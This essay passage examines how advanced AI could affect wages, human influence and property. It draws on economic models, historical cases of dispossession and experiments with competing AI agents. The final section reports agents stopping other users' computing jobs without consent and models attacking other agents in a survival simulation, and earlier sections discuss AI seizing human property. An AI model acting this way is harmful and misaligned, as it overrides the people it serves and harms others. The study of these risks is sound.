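Smith expects something like the second row, in which demand for AI makes chips more valuable. In the third row, better software lets the AI do the same work with a tenth of the computing power, and the wage falls back to where it started. In the last row, the wage stays high, but AI systems have bid up the price of the land and energy that people need to grow food.

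Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result about wages in a model of an economy where computers can do all valuable work. Wages settle at the opportunity cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. Labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, but the average wage is still higher than before AI. One reason for this better outcome is that output in the model eventually grows in step with computing power and labour, and shortages of land or energy don't limit it.

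### What happened to horses

*Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* reproduces a passage from the economic historian Gregory Clark about how horses lost their jobs to machines in this way. The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the railways had taken over long-distance haulage, because horses still ploughed fields and carried goods to and from stations. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number fell to below two million by 1924. Clark observes that all of the horses could have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed.

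Horse feed had become cheaper, according to *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Smith thinks the real problem was that horses took up city land and their keepers' time, both of which had become more valuable for other purposes. People still keep horses for pleasure, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, but far fewer than before the car. Similarly, jobs in which customers prefer a human, such as those in sport and entertainment, may survive without providing work for everyone who wants it.

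The history of horses shows that a long rise in demand for a kind of worker can end abruptly. It is a weaker guide to how people would live afterwards, because horses owned nothing, could not vote, and had no say in how many foals people bred, whereas humans currently own almost everything and run the governments that would have to respond.

### Models with a fixed supply of land

Matthew Barnett, who argued for letting AI systems earn money, expects human wages to fall a long way eventually. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

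*Y* = *A* *L*<sup>a</sup> *K*<sup>b</sup> *W*<sup>c</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. AIs that can do any job count as extra labour, so building more of them lowers the wage unless something else grows too.

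With invented exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a thousandfold increase in labour alone would cut the wage to about 6% of its original level. Barnett thinks AI might outgrow other capital for a time, because the world's computing power doubles every few years while doubling America's railways would be a monumental project. If capital also grew a thousandfold, the wage would only halve. A millionfold increase in both would cut the wage to a quarter of its original level, and technology that made everything four times as productive would restore it. If land were harder to replace than the formula assumes, wages would fall faster.

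Barnett finds it plausible that new technology will keep wages rising for many years after AI can do every job, but he doubts that it can do so forever. Growth of 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, which he thinks is physically impossible. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

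In an economy with only human workers, starvation would eventually stop wages from falling, because deaths would make labour scarce and push wages up again. But if AI systems can do the same work for less than it costs to feed a person, deaths will not make labour scarce, because new systems will replace the workers who die.

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, models this as a race between two populations. The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth tends to keep people close to subsistence. Korinek treats humans and AI agents alike, since both supply labour and both use resources to maintain themselves and multiply. As the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports him saying, people consume food and machines absorb electricity, but "the basic economic function is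 the same". In the simplest version of his model, output is

*Y* = *T*<sup>α</sup>(*A*<sub>h</sub>*L*<sub>h</sub> + *A*<sub>m</sub>*L*<sub>m</sub>)<sup>1−α</sup>

where *T* is a fixed resource such as land or energy, *L*<sub>h</sub> and *L*<sub>m</sub> are the numbers of humans and machines, and *A*<sub>h</sub> and *A*<sub>m</sub> are how productive each is. Suppose a machine costs *s*<sub>m</sub> to run and a human costs *s*<sub>h</sub> to keep alive. If machines earn only wages, they multiply until another machine produces just enough to cover its own running cost. A human who is less productive earns proportionally less, so the human wage is *s*<sub>m</sub>*A*<sub>h</sub>/*A*<sub>m</sub>. People can live on this only if

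*A*<sub>h</sub>/*s*<sub>h</sub> ≥ *A*<sub>m</sub>/*s*<sub>m</sub>

To earn what they need, people must produce at least as much as a machine for each dollar of upkeep. If a machine produces ten times as much as a person and costs twice as much to run, the person earns a fifth of what they need.

Korinek proves that if machines keep becoming more productive, human wages and numbers both fall towards zero, with three exceptions. Humans survive if they own all the land and other fixed resources, so that machines earn no more than their upkeep. They also survive if they live on resources that AI has no use for, or if AI needs something that only human labour can produce. The decline in the model involves no attacks, and it need not involve famine either, since people who cannot afford the space to raise children may have fewer of them. A shortage of human customers would not stop it, because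 machines could produce goods for one another.

The exception about ownership is in tension with Salib and Goldstein's proposal that AI systems own property so that they have something to lose. The two ideas are compatible if AI systems may earn wages and sign contracts but may not buy land or sources of energy. People would also have to keep what they owned, however much an AI offered for it. A law could forbid such sales or give everyone a permanent right to a share of the energy supply, but either rule would need an enforcer that the AI systems could not bribe or overpower.

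### What limits AI in 2026

Shortages of equipment and power currently hold AI back more than a lack of money does. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion that year, and that the figure should rise by another 75% in 2026. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, computer memory and advanced packaging (the assembly of chips into finished processors) as bottlenecks, but does not list land.

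This combines the two cases that Salib and Goldstein describe. People can live without memory chips and advanced packaging, so a shortage of these leaves room for human workers. Households and other industries also depend on turbines, transformers and power lines, so data centres compete with them directly. The most important shortage could change within a few years as companies build more chip factories or power stations.

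Data centres still use a small part of the world's electricity.

| | Figure |
|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres, 2025 | 485 terawatt-hours |
| All electricity used, 2025 | 28,600 terawatt-hours |
| Data centres' share, 2025 | 1.7% |
| Projected use by data centres, 2030 | 950 terawatt-hours, about 3% of the total |
| Growth in data centres' use, 2025 | 17% |
| Growth in all electricity use, 2025 | 3% |

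The data-centre totals are IEA estimates from Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, and the world total is from IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The data-centre totals cover all centres, including those that store photographs or run websites. Electricity use by AI-focused centres grew much faster, by 50% in 2025, according to BusinessGreen's *Electricity use from AI data centres surged 50 per cent in 2025*. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that this use will triple by 2030 and says later growth could exceed the agency's main forecast if companies overcome the bottlenecks.

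If data centres' electricity use kept growing by 17% a year and other use by about 3%, data centres would take more than thirty years to use as much electricity as everything else combined. People would feel the competition much sooner in places where data centres cluster, as the Cornell estimate for Dallas and Fort Worth suggests. That estimate was for wholesale power, and household bills would normally rise by a smaller percentage because they also cover wires and other costs. Such increases are still far from the future in which AI prices people out of food.

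### Gradual disempowerment

People who could still afford food might lose their say in how the world is run. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if AI improved slowly, no AI ever tried to seize power, and each system did what its owner asked. Markets, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters even more that these institutions cannot function without people, which AI could change.

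Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because employers need their work. If employers needed AI instead, the money would go to the owners of AI, or to AI systems that could own property, and companies would produce what those buyers wanted. A firm that insisted on human oversight might lose business to faster rivals. Workers would have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon do, which would speed up their replacement.

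Wages might fall with little warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all. The number of working horses followed a similar path.

Governments also depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices. Many governments expanded schooling and voting partly because they needed skilled workers and willing troops. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that relied on taxes from AI companies to a "rentier state", which gets much of its income from oil or another resource and so can give less attention to its citizens. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI police might not refuse, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it began.

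In culture, ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, those posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' systems can now take on the same character. Sydney did little damage, and it spread partly because people found it fascinating, so it is only slight evidence that an idea could spread without human help.

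One institution might not be able to correct another. A company that grew rich by replacing workers could spend some of its profits lobbying against limits on AI or persuading the public that such limits were unnecessary, and each success would make the next one easier.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may live better than ever while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In the absolute kind, people struggle to get necessities because AI has bid up the price of land and energy, or because suppliers no longer find it worthwhile to serve them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a similar danger, in which people can consume or reinvest only the output that AI agents don't absorb. If the agents pursue measurable targets that differ from what people want, they can absorb so much that people have high incomes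 on paper but failing infrastructure. If output grows fast enough to cover what the agents use, people become much richer.

Relative disempowerment requires no hostility, but AI police who crushed protests would be hostile, even if they were only following orders. So people could lose their influence peacefully and later find they had no defence against force.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a related one, and notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment generally assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Shortages of chips or power could interrupt that progress and give people more time to respond. Even without much further improvement, though, AI could weaken people's bargaining position in jobs it could already do.

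### Property, redistribution and votes

People could keep some economic influence by owning things. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would make wages collapse, but expect most people to become much better off through other income, including returns on investments. They published this on the website of Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, so they have an interest in welcoming automation. Assadi, who told AXRP that humans could live entirely on income from property, works there too.

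Owning shares gives people little control if managers leave the decisions to AI, and investment income does nothing for people without savings.

Governments could support those people, and a rich economy could afford it. Paying $5,000 a year to each of the world's eight billion people would take $40 trillion, which is roughly a third of the world's current output but only 3 or 4% of an economy ten times as large. Kulveit and colleagues question whether governments would keep paying. Citizens have some power over their government today because it needs their taxes, but that power would shift to the government if they lived on its payments instead.

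Oil states show that this risk is real but avoidable. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it remained one while saving much of the revenue in a public fund. A strong political system can evidently survive a large income that depends little on most people's work. But Norway still needed Norwegians to run its industries and serve in its army, so AI would be a harder test.

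Smith expects most governments to step in before AI takes the energy that people need to live. He also gives two examples of markets diverting resources from local people to richer buyers far away. Farm businesses use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Crops grown for sale probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. India was then under British rule, and the people who starved had no vote in the government that could have stopped it.

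Votes might count for less if AI drafted the laws, advised the ministers and commanded the police. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to track AI's share of GDP and how many major corporate decisions it makes, so that people notice the change in time. Senator Bernie Sanders has already called for a hard cap on data centres, while Smith prefers milder restrictions. Voters are in a strong position to demand such rules while employers, tax offices and armies still need people. If they waited until they were no longer needed, they would have to rely on the goodwill of whoever controlled the AI.

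## What history shows about dealings between very unequal groups

The historical record is mixed on whether competitors can stay at peace when one is far stronger than the other. People who expect powerful AI systems to take whatever they want often say that humans don't trade with ants, while those who expect AI systems to respect human property reply that conquerors seldom take everything.

### Trading with ants

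Katja Grace (2023), the lead researcher at AI Impacts, argues that ants could do useful work for humans, and that most people are wrong to think humans don't trade with them because they have nothing to offer. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase pests off crops and look for leaks inside walls. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar. Grace estimates that a colony could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria for $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. People could get almost none of this work by force, because all they can do to ants is kill them.

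Grace concludes that the main obstacle to making deals with ants is communication, though ants may also lack the memory to keep an agreement. Even a simple message would help, such as an offer of honey in the garden if the ants left the house. AI systems can already talk to people, so this obstacle does not apply to them.

The greater honeyguide, a wild African bird, offers some support for her argument. It leads people to bees' nests and eats the wax they leave behind. In 2016, Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found that playing the traditional call of Mozambican honey-hunters raised the chance of finding a nest with a bird's help from 17% to 54%. But in much of Africa the partnership has faded as people have turned to beekeeping and shop-bought sugar, even though the birds can still find bees. Readers of Grace's essay objected that AI might likewise stop needing people's help, because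 it might build machines that did any human job for less.

People also communicate fairly well with dogs and horses, yet they own them and breed replacements for the uncooperative ones. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the theory of trade assumes each partner owns itself and can refuse to deal. If England had conquered Portugal instead of trading with it, England's ruler would still have had reason to give each country the work it did best, but the welfare of the Portuguese would have depended on what the ruler wanted.

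Some people might also refuse to keep a bargain. If 1% of the world's eight billion people responded to an order to move by sabotaging the AI's equipment, the AI would face 80 million saboteurs and might decide not to offer a bargain.

Grace expects people to become less useful to AI than ants could be to people, because ants can do things that people can't. Even then, she argues, people could get out of the AI's way and save it the effort of killing them. This would help people only if they had somewhere else to live.

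### Alaska and British India

Assadi prefers human examples. He puts the value of Alaska's property, excluding what the federal government owns, at about $1 trillion, or roughly $3,000 for every other American. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily defeat them in a war. He thinks they leave Alaskans alone mainly because other property owners would fear being next. Daniel Filan replied on AXRP that his own position is much like an Alaskan's, but a productive AI would have little in common with an idle human.

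Alaska Natives did much better in land disputes once they could delay something that a stronger party wanted. In 1955, the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal government owed a Tlingit clan nothing for timber taken from its ancestral land, because Congress had never recognised the land as the clan's. In 1968, oil companies found an enormous oil field in northern Alaska and wanted to build a pipeline across land that Alaska Natives claimed. The claims held up the project, and in 1971 Congress settled them by giving Alaska Natives about 44 million acres, or 12% of the state, and nearly $1 billion.

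Governments have also robbed minorities without frightening most other owners. In 1942, the American government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, into camps, and many lost their farms, shops and homes. Other Americans kept investing because they could see that they were not in the targeted group. German Jews had been citizens under the same laws as their neighbours, but the Nazis stripped them of their property and then murdered those who had not escaped. Assadi attributes the Holocaust to irrational ideology. That may explain why the Nazis did it, but it does not explain why so many other owners felt safe. AI systems might likewise expect their own property to be safe if only human owners were at risk.

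British India fits his argument better. When British rule ended in 1947, more than 500 princes still governed about two-fifths of the territory. The East India Company had annexed several princely states in the years before 1857, which helped provoke a huge rebellion that year. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the remaining princes' rights. Britain also needed Indians, who grew the crops, paid the taxes and made up most of the army. Around 1900, fewer than 200,000 Britons lived among nearly 300 million Indians.

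People who kept their land could still starve. A famine in 1769–70 killed at least a million people in Bengal, yet the East India Company collected more land tax there in 1771 than it had in 1768.

On AXRP, Assadi added that the Spanish gave members of the Aztec royal family noble titles because this made Mexico easier to rule. He also told a story about Mongols who planned to turn China into pasture but let the Chinese live because Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead. He credits the story to *The Secret History of the Mongols*, but it comes from Chinese accounts of Yelü Chucai's life, whose writers admired him, so it may not be true.

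### The removal of the Cherokee

By 1830 the Cherokee had adopted much of the white American way of life, and had a written constitution and a newspaper printed partly in their own script. Assadi blames their removal on President Andrew Jackson's racism and on a government too weak to keep settlers off their land. He contrasts the removal with Thomas Jefferson's policy of encouraging native peoples to farm intensively, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest.

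Jefferson's record makes the contrast less sharp. In 1802, his administration promised Georgia to end native land claims there as soon as it could peacefully and on reasonable terms. The next year he wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential native people run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay. He expected their peoples to eventually become citizens or move beyond the Mississippi. On AXRP, Assadi said he was no expert on this history and described Jefferson's plan as a "semi-coerced sale".

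In 1832, the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling and Jackson did not enforce it. A small Cherokee faction signed a removal treaty in 1835. Three years later, soldiers began forcing out most of the roughly 16,000 Cherokee, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 died in camps or on the journey west. The treaty's terms resembled the message Grace imagined giving to ants, "go over there and we won't kill you". The new land was not safe either, because by 1907 the government had divided most of it into private plots and made it part of Oklahoma.

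Assadi argues that removal was irrational because it gave other native peoples good reason to distrust the United States. The Seminole of Florida did fight removal for seven years, in a war that killed about 1,500 American soldiers and cost the United States more than $30 million. But the historian Claudio Saunt estimates that the government roughly recovered the cost of removing native peoples by selling their land, and planters who bought the land gained more. White Georgians also remained confident in their own property, even though many had won Cherokee land in a state lottery.

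### Tasmania

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was clearly rational. By his account, rising seas isolated the island about 12,000 years ago, and its people gradually lost almost all their technology, perhaps even the ability to make fire. He compares them to humans of half a million years ago. He says the British had no authorities to negotiate with, and that the survivors died out in exile for reasons nobody fully understands.

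Much of this is wrong or disputed. Aboriginal Tasmanians were modern humans whose ancestors had arrived about 40,000 years ago. They did stop making bone tools and mostly stopped eating fish thousands of years before the British came. Some researchers think small, isolated populations forget skills, while others think the Tasmanians dropped what they no longer needed. They still built canoes that could reach offshore islands, and the historian Rebe Taylor found little support for the claim about fire.

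Aboriginal people also fought effectively. They killed more than 200 colonists between 1824 and 1831, by the historian Nicholas Clements's count. Colonists probably killed several times as many Aboriginal people, though Keith Windschuttle argued in 2002 for a much lower figure. In 1830, the governor sent about 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts to drive Aboriginal people out, but the men captured only two.

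Negotiation was possible too. At the end of 1831, a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded the last fighters of two eastern nations to stop. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that they did so in return for promises that the government later broke. In 1846, exiles on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had kept their side of an agreement with the governor. (On AXRP, Assadi called the place of exile Baffin Island, which is in the Canadian Arctic.)

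Most of the roughly 200 Aboriginal Tasmanians exiled to Flinders Island died of influenza, pneumonia and other infections, and only 47 remained when the government closed the settlement in 1847. But Aboriginal Tasmanians did not die out. Many families descend from Aboriginal women who lived with seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait, as Assadi acknowledged on AXRP. Others descend from Fanny Cochrane Smith, who recorded songs in her language in 1899 and 1903. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Assadi doubts many such claims of identity, and some Aboriginal Tasmanians dispute some of them, but they don't dispute that the older families survived.

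Tasmania is a grim precedent. The British settled there in 1803 and within about thirty years had destroyed an independent society that had lasted for tens of thousands of years.

### Why some groups lost nearly everything

Assadi thinks total dispossession is more likely when the gap between two groups is very large and they do not share a legal system. The gap in technology explains only part of the difference. In neighbouring Victoria, Aboriginal people used a wider range of tools than the Tasmanians, but their population still fell by about 80% within twenty years of British settlement. The Cherokee won in American courts but still lost their land.

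The stronger side's goals seem to matter more. The historian Patrick Wolfe distinguished colonies that relied on native labour from those where settlers wanted the land for themselves.

| Weaker group | What the stronger side wanted | What the weaker group kept |
|---|---|---|
| Princes and farmers in British India | Taxes, soldiers and trade | Much of their land, often under heavy taxes |
| Alaska Natives | Oil and a pipeline route | About 12% of the state |
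| Cherokee | Farmland and gold | Land further west, most of which they later lost |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Grazing land | Almost no land until the 1990s |

Tasmania's sheep farmers had convicts to work for them, so they had little use for Aboriginal labour. If AI systems came to have a use for people's land and energy but not their labour, humans would be in a similar position to Aboriginal Tasmanians.

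Weaker groups also did better when they had a choice of allies. In the eighteenth century, native peoples around the Great Lakes got better terms from Britain and France because each empire wanted their help against the other. After 1815 they had no rival empire to turn to, and they lost land quickly.

Promises meant little when a government could not or would not restrain its own people. Tasmanian officials put up painted boards that showed a colonist hanging for killing an Aboriginal man, but no court there ever hanged a colonist for that crime. On AXRP, Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and that one seizure could encourage others. If 200 such AIs acted independently, the chance of at least one seizure would be 63%. Assadi replied that the other AIs might police the offender to protect the property system.

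### Neanderthals

Neanderthals had lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years before modern humans arrived. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans in Europe for several thousand years. The two groups interbred, and most people outside Africa have about 1–2% Neanderthal DNA. There is hardly any direct evidence that they fought. A Neanderthal from Shanidar Cave in Iraq had a rib wound that could have come from a modern human's spear, but an accident or another Neanderthal could also have caused it.

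Researchers have used computer models to compare possible causes of the Neanderthals' extinction. In simulations that Axel Timmermann published in 2020, Neanderthals died out at a realistic time only if modern humans were better at exploiting the same food. Abrupt climate change and interbreeding had less effect. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed in 2017 that modern humans might not have needed any advantage. If both groups were equally capable but more modern humans kept arriving from Africa, the Neanderthals would eventually die out by chance alone.

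In 2019, Krist Vaesen and colleagues modelled Neanderthal populations without modern humans. They found that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and random changes in births and deaths could have wiped out small populations within 10,000 years.

These models cannot show what happened, because each result depends on uncertain assumptions about population sizes and abilities. In all of them, Neanderthals can die out without organised killing. But Neanderthals and modern humans hunted many of the same animals, so their needs overlapped far more than those of people and AI systems do now.

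### Whether trade reduces violence

Salib and Goldstein support their plan for contracts with evidence that rivals who trade fight less. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, Jha (2013) compared Indian towns that had been medieval ports with otherwise similar towns. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims had an advantage in overseas trade because pilgrimages to Mecca brought together merchants from around the Indian Ocean. Hindus could neither copy nor seize this advantage. Because any Muslim could enter the trade fairly easily, Muslim merchants competed with one another, which gave Hindus a share of the gains.

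Between 1850 and 1950, long after Europeans had ended this advantage, the old ports were five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots than similar towns. Between 1950 and 1995 they were about half as prone. Traders might have chosen towns that were already tolerant, so Jha also examined places that became ports because they had natural harbours, and found similar reductions. Ports that later silted up also stayed more peaceful, but modern overseas ports did not show this effect.

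Trade has not protected every useful minority. Jha mentions attacks on Chinese people in Indonesia, South Asians in East Africa and Jews in Europe. He expects more violence where one group can copy the other's skills, seize what makes the other useful or gain by driving out a competitor. Medieval craft skills left a legacy of more violence in towns that were not ports, where Hindu and Muslim craftsmen were more likely to compete for patrons. Trade would give an AI little reason to keep the peace if it could learn human skills and seize human equipment.

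Salib and Goldstein cite a similar case in Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese, as Assadi's argument would predict. But the Inquisition continued despite the damage to trade, and used the seized wealth to find more victims.

In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) tested the effect of financial assets with a randomised experiment. Before Israel's 2015 election, they assigned 1,036 Jewish Israeli voters to receive either $50 or $100 in Israeli or Palestinian assets, or a voucher to buy assets. A control group of 309 received nothing. Participants could trade a tenth of their holdings each week for up to seven weeks.

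| | Control group | Offered assets |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for left-wing parties, which favoured peace talks | 24.8% | 30.9% |
| Voted for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of them | 35.8% | 31.2% |

Voting intentions still differed a year later. Israeli and Palestinian assets had similar effects overall, and people who had to cash out before the election shifted at least as much as the others, so they were probably not just voting to protect their investments. Jha and Shayo think that following the market made them more aware of what conflict costs the economy. The experiment measured votes and attitudes, not violence. A capable AI could also presumably work out the cost of a war without owning shares.

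Evidence from whole countries is more mixed. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider, which found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite John Oneal and Bruce Russett, who found that countries that depended more on trade with each other fought less between 1885 and 1992. Oneal and Russett measured each pair's dependence by the country that depended less on the trade, because it had less to lose from a fight. An AI might well be the less dependent party in its dealings with humans.

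Other researchers dispute that trade reduces conflict. In 1996, Barbieri found that between 1870 and 1938, countries that depended heavily on each other's trade were more likely to have military disputes. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny argued in 2004 that conflict reduces trade, and that trade had no clear effect on conflict once they accounted for this. In 2010, Oneal, Russett and Håvard Hegre defended the claim that trade reduces conflict.

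In 2008, Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but their trade with other countries makes it more likely, because each side then depends less on the other. AI systems that could get what they needed from one another would similarly lose less by attacking people.

The First World War is the best-known counterexample to the idea that trade prevents war. In 1914, Britain was Germany's largest export market, and London insurers covered German merchant ships. The journalist Norman Angell had argued in a bestselling book that even the winner of such a war would gain nothing. Salib and Goldstein list the war as one that arguably began because one side feared a rival's growing strength.

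Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argued in 2012 that the First World War was not a failure of trade, because the crisis began among eastern powers that depended less on one another economically and then spread through alliances. If they are right, people who traded peacefully with some AI systems could still be drawn into a war that others started.

### Gaps in the evidence

Written history may make total replacement look rarer than it was, because a people that disappears may leave only bones and tools, while one that survives conquest can tell its own story and correct its historians, as Aboriginal Tasmanians have done. DNA from ancient graves suggests that newcomers replaced about 90% of Britain's gene pool within a few centuries of 2500 BC, and nobody knows how much violence this involved. Written history also underrepresents peaceful coexistence, because chroniclers have less to say about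 neighbours who leave each other alone.

The people in all these cases had the same bodily needs and similar minds. Their shared needs made some conflicts worse. Tasmanian settlers grazed sheep on the grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted, whereas an AI would not need to graze sheep or hunt for food. But similarity also helped the weaker side, because conquerors could pity their subjects, marry them and learn their languages. Many white Americans opposed the removal of native peoples, and the law that authorised it passed the House of Representatives by only five votes.

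Human conquerors could not multiply quickly. The British could not have replaced 300 million Indians, so they had to rule through them and live on their taxes. An AI that could copy itself would not depend on a conquered population in that way.

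## How today's AI systems behave when they compete

Human conquerors are at best a rough guide to AI, but researchers can also observe how AI systems behave when they compete. In most of these experiments, language models compete with one another or work for a fictional company that may replace them. None sets AI against humanity as a whole. The most informative experiments include a comparison, such as the same task without the threat of replacement, which helps separate the effects of competition from those of the instructions and the model's assigned role.

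### Repeated games

Early tests had the same two players repeat games such as the prisoner's dilemma many times. In Akata and colleagues' *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 usually scored well, but if the other player betrayed it once, it betrayed that player in every later round. It started to cooperate again when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

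GPT-4 did worse in the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. People often take turns, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even against a program that alternated. It could predict the program's next move, and it played better when the researchers made it state its prediction before choosing. Poor coordination is a better explanation for GPT-4's behaviour than hostility.

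Later models varied widely. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, compared models in tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini models exploited partners that cooperated, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores, and Anthropic's Claude was the most likely to resume cooperation after a betrayal. All of them played under the same rules and payoffs, so competition alone cannot explain why some exploited their partners.

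Being alike does not guarantee cooperation either. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), AI agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk. They all settled on the same strategy, then betrayed one another at the same moment, and their scores collapsed. Similarity could in principle help, though. In the earlier example with armed neighbours, a player certain that its copy would make the same choice would get 3 by holding back and only 1 by attacking.

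These games are a narrow test. Textbooks discuss them at length, so a model may repeat a strategy from its training data. The games also give each player only two moves and a score to increase, so a player cannot negotiate or look for another way to reach its goal.

### Agents that share a resource

Office work gives agents more choices. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied how several users' agents behave when they have to share a resource, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. It compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single agent that served everyone. The resource was equally scarce in both cases, so scarcity alone could not explain any difference.

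| Shared resource and measure of success | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Time to test code before a release: share of the best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar, with each patient's facts spread over several calls: share of urgent cases handled properly | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
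| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |

The agents in these teams could send each other messages or comments. Without this communication, teams sharing the computing budget did far worse, reaching 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

Much of the loss seems to have come from inaction and missed messages. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, and an agent often completed the order before seeing the request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases unchanged, 45% honoured the request, compared with 73% when a rule blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

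Some agents interfered with their rivals. When sharing the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. Disabling someone else's work to free up computing power was, in this case, a mildly hostile means to an end. It usually went with a higher score for the group as a whole, presumably because it moved resources to more valuable jobs. A Claude model judged whether the other agents had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

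In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues improved the agents' results by telling them to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5 teams then handled 95% of cases properly, up from 71% and above the single agent's 84%. Instructions about booking appointments would probably have helped less if the agents had been determined to beat each other.

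Agents can also waste a resource by all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent had one job and chose one of two computer servers to process it. In one test, nine jobs remained, and the first server could process six and the second two. The agents had just learned that the first server was working again after a failure. In all 24 runs with a full description of how the server might recover, every Claude Haiku 5.5 agent chose the first server, so the group finished six jobs when it could have finished eight. Each agent had a two in three chance of success there, but any one of them would have been certain to succeed by switching to the second server.

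The agents therefore failed even by selfish standards. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents spread out more and completed more jobs. Anthropic found a more extreme case of crowding when it asked agents to manage jobs for a system that could handle only a few. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Competition caused harm here without hostility, since the agents blocked one another only by trying to get their own work done.

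### A simulated world in which agents can kill

Some models do attack when an experiment allows killing and removes most alternatives. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed models in a simple grid world where agents need energy to live. Agents can gather energy, share it, use it to reproduce, or take it by killing another agent. When energy was plentiful, agents multiplied and some shared with their neighbours.

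In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other source of energy. Staying still used one unit per step, so killing the other agent could at most roughly double an agent's remaining time. Three of the eight models attacked. The table shows those three and two that did not.

| Model | Runs with an attack | Runs with an attack when told it was a game | Runs with sharing |
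|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
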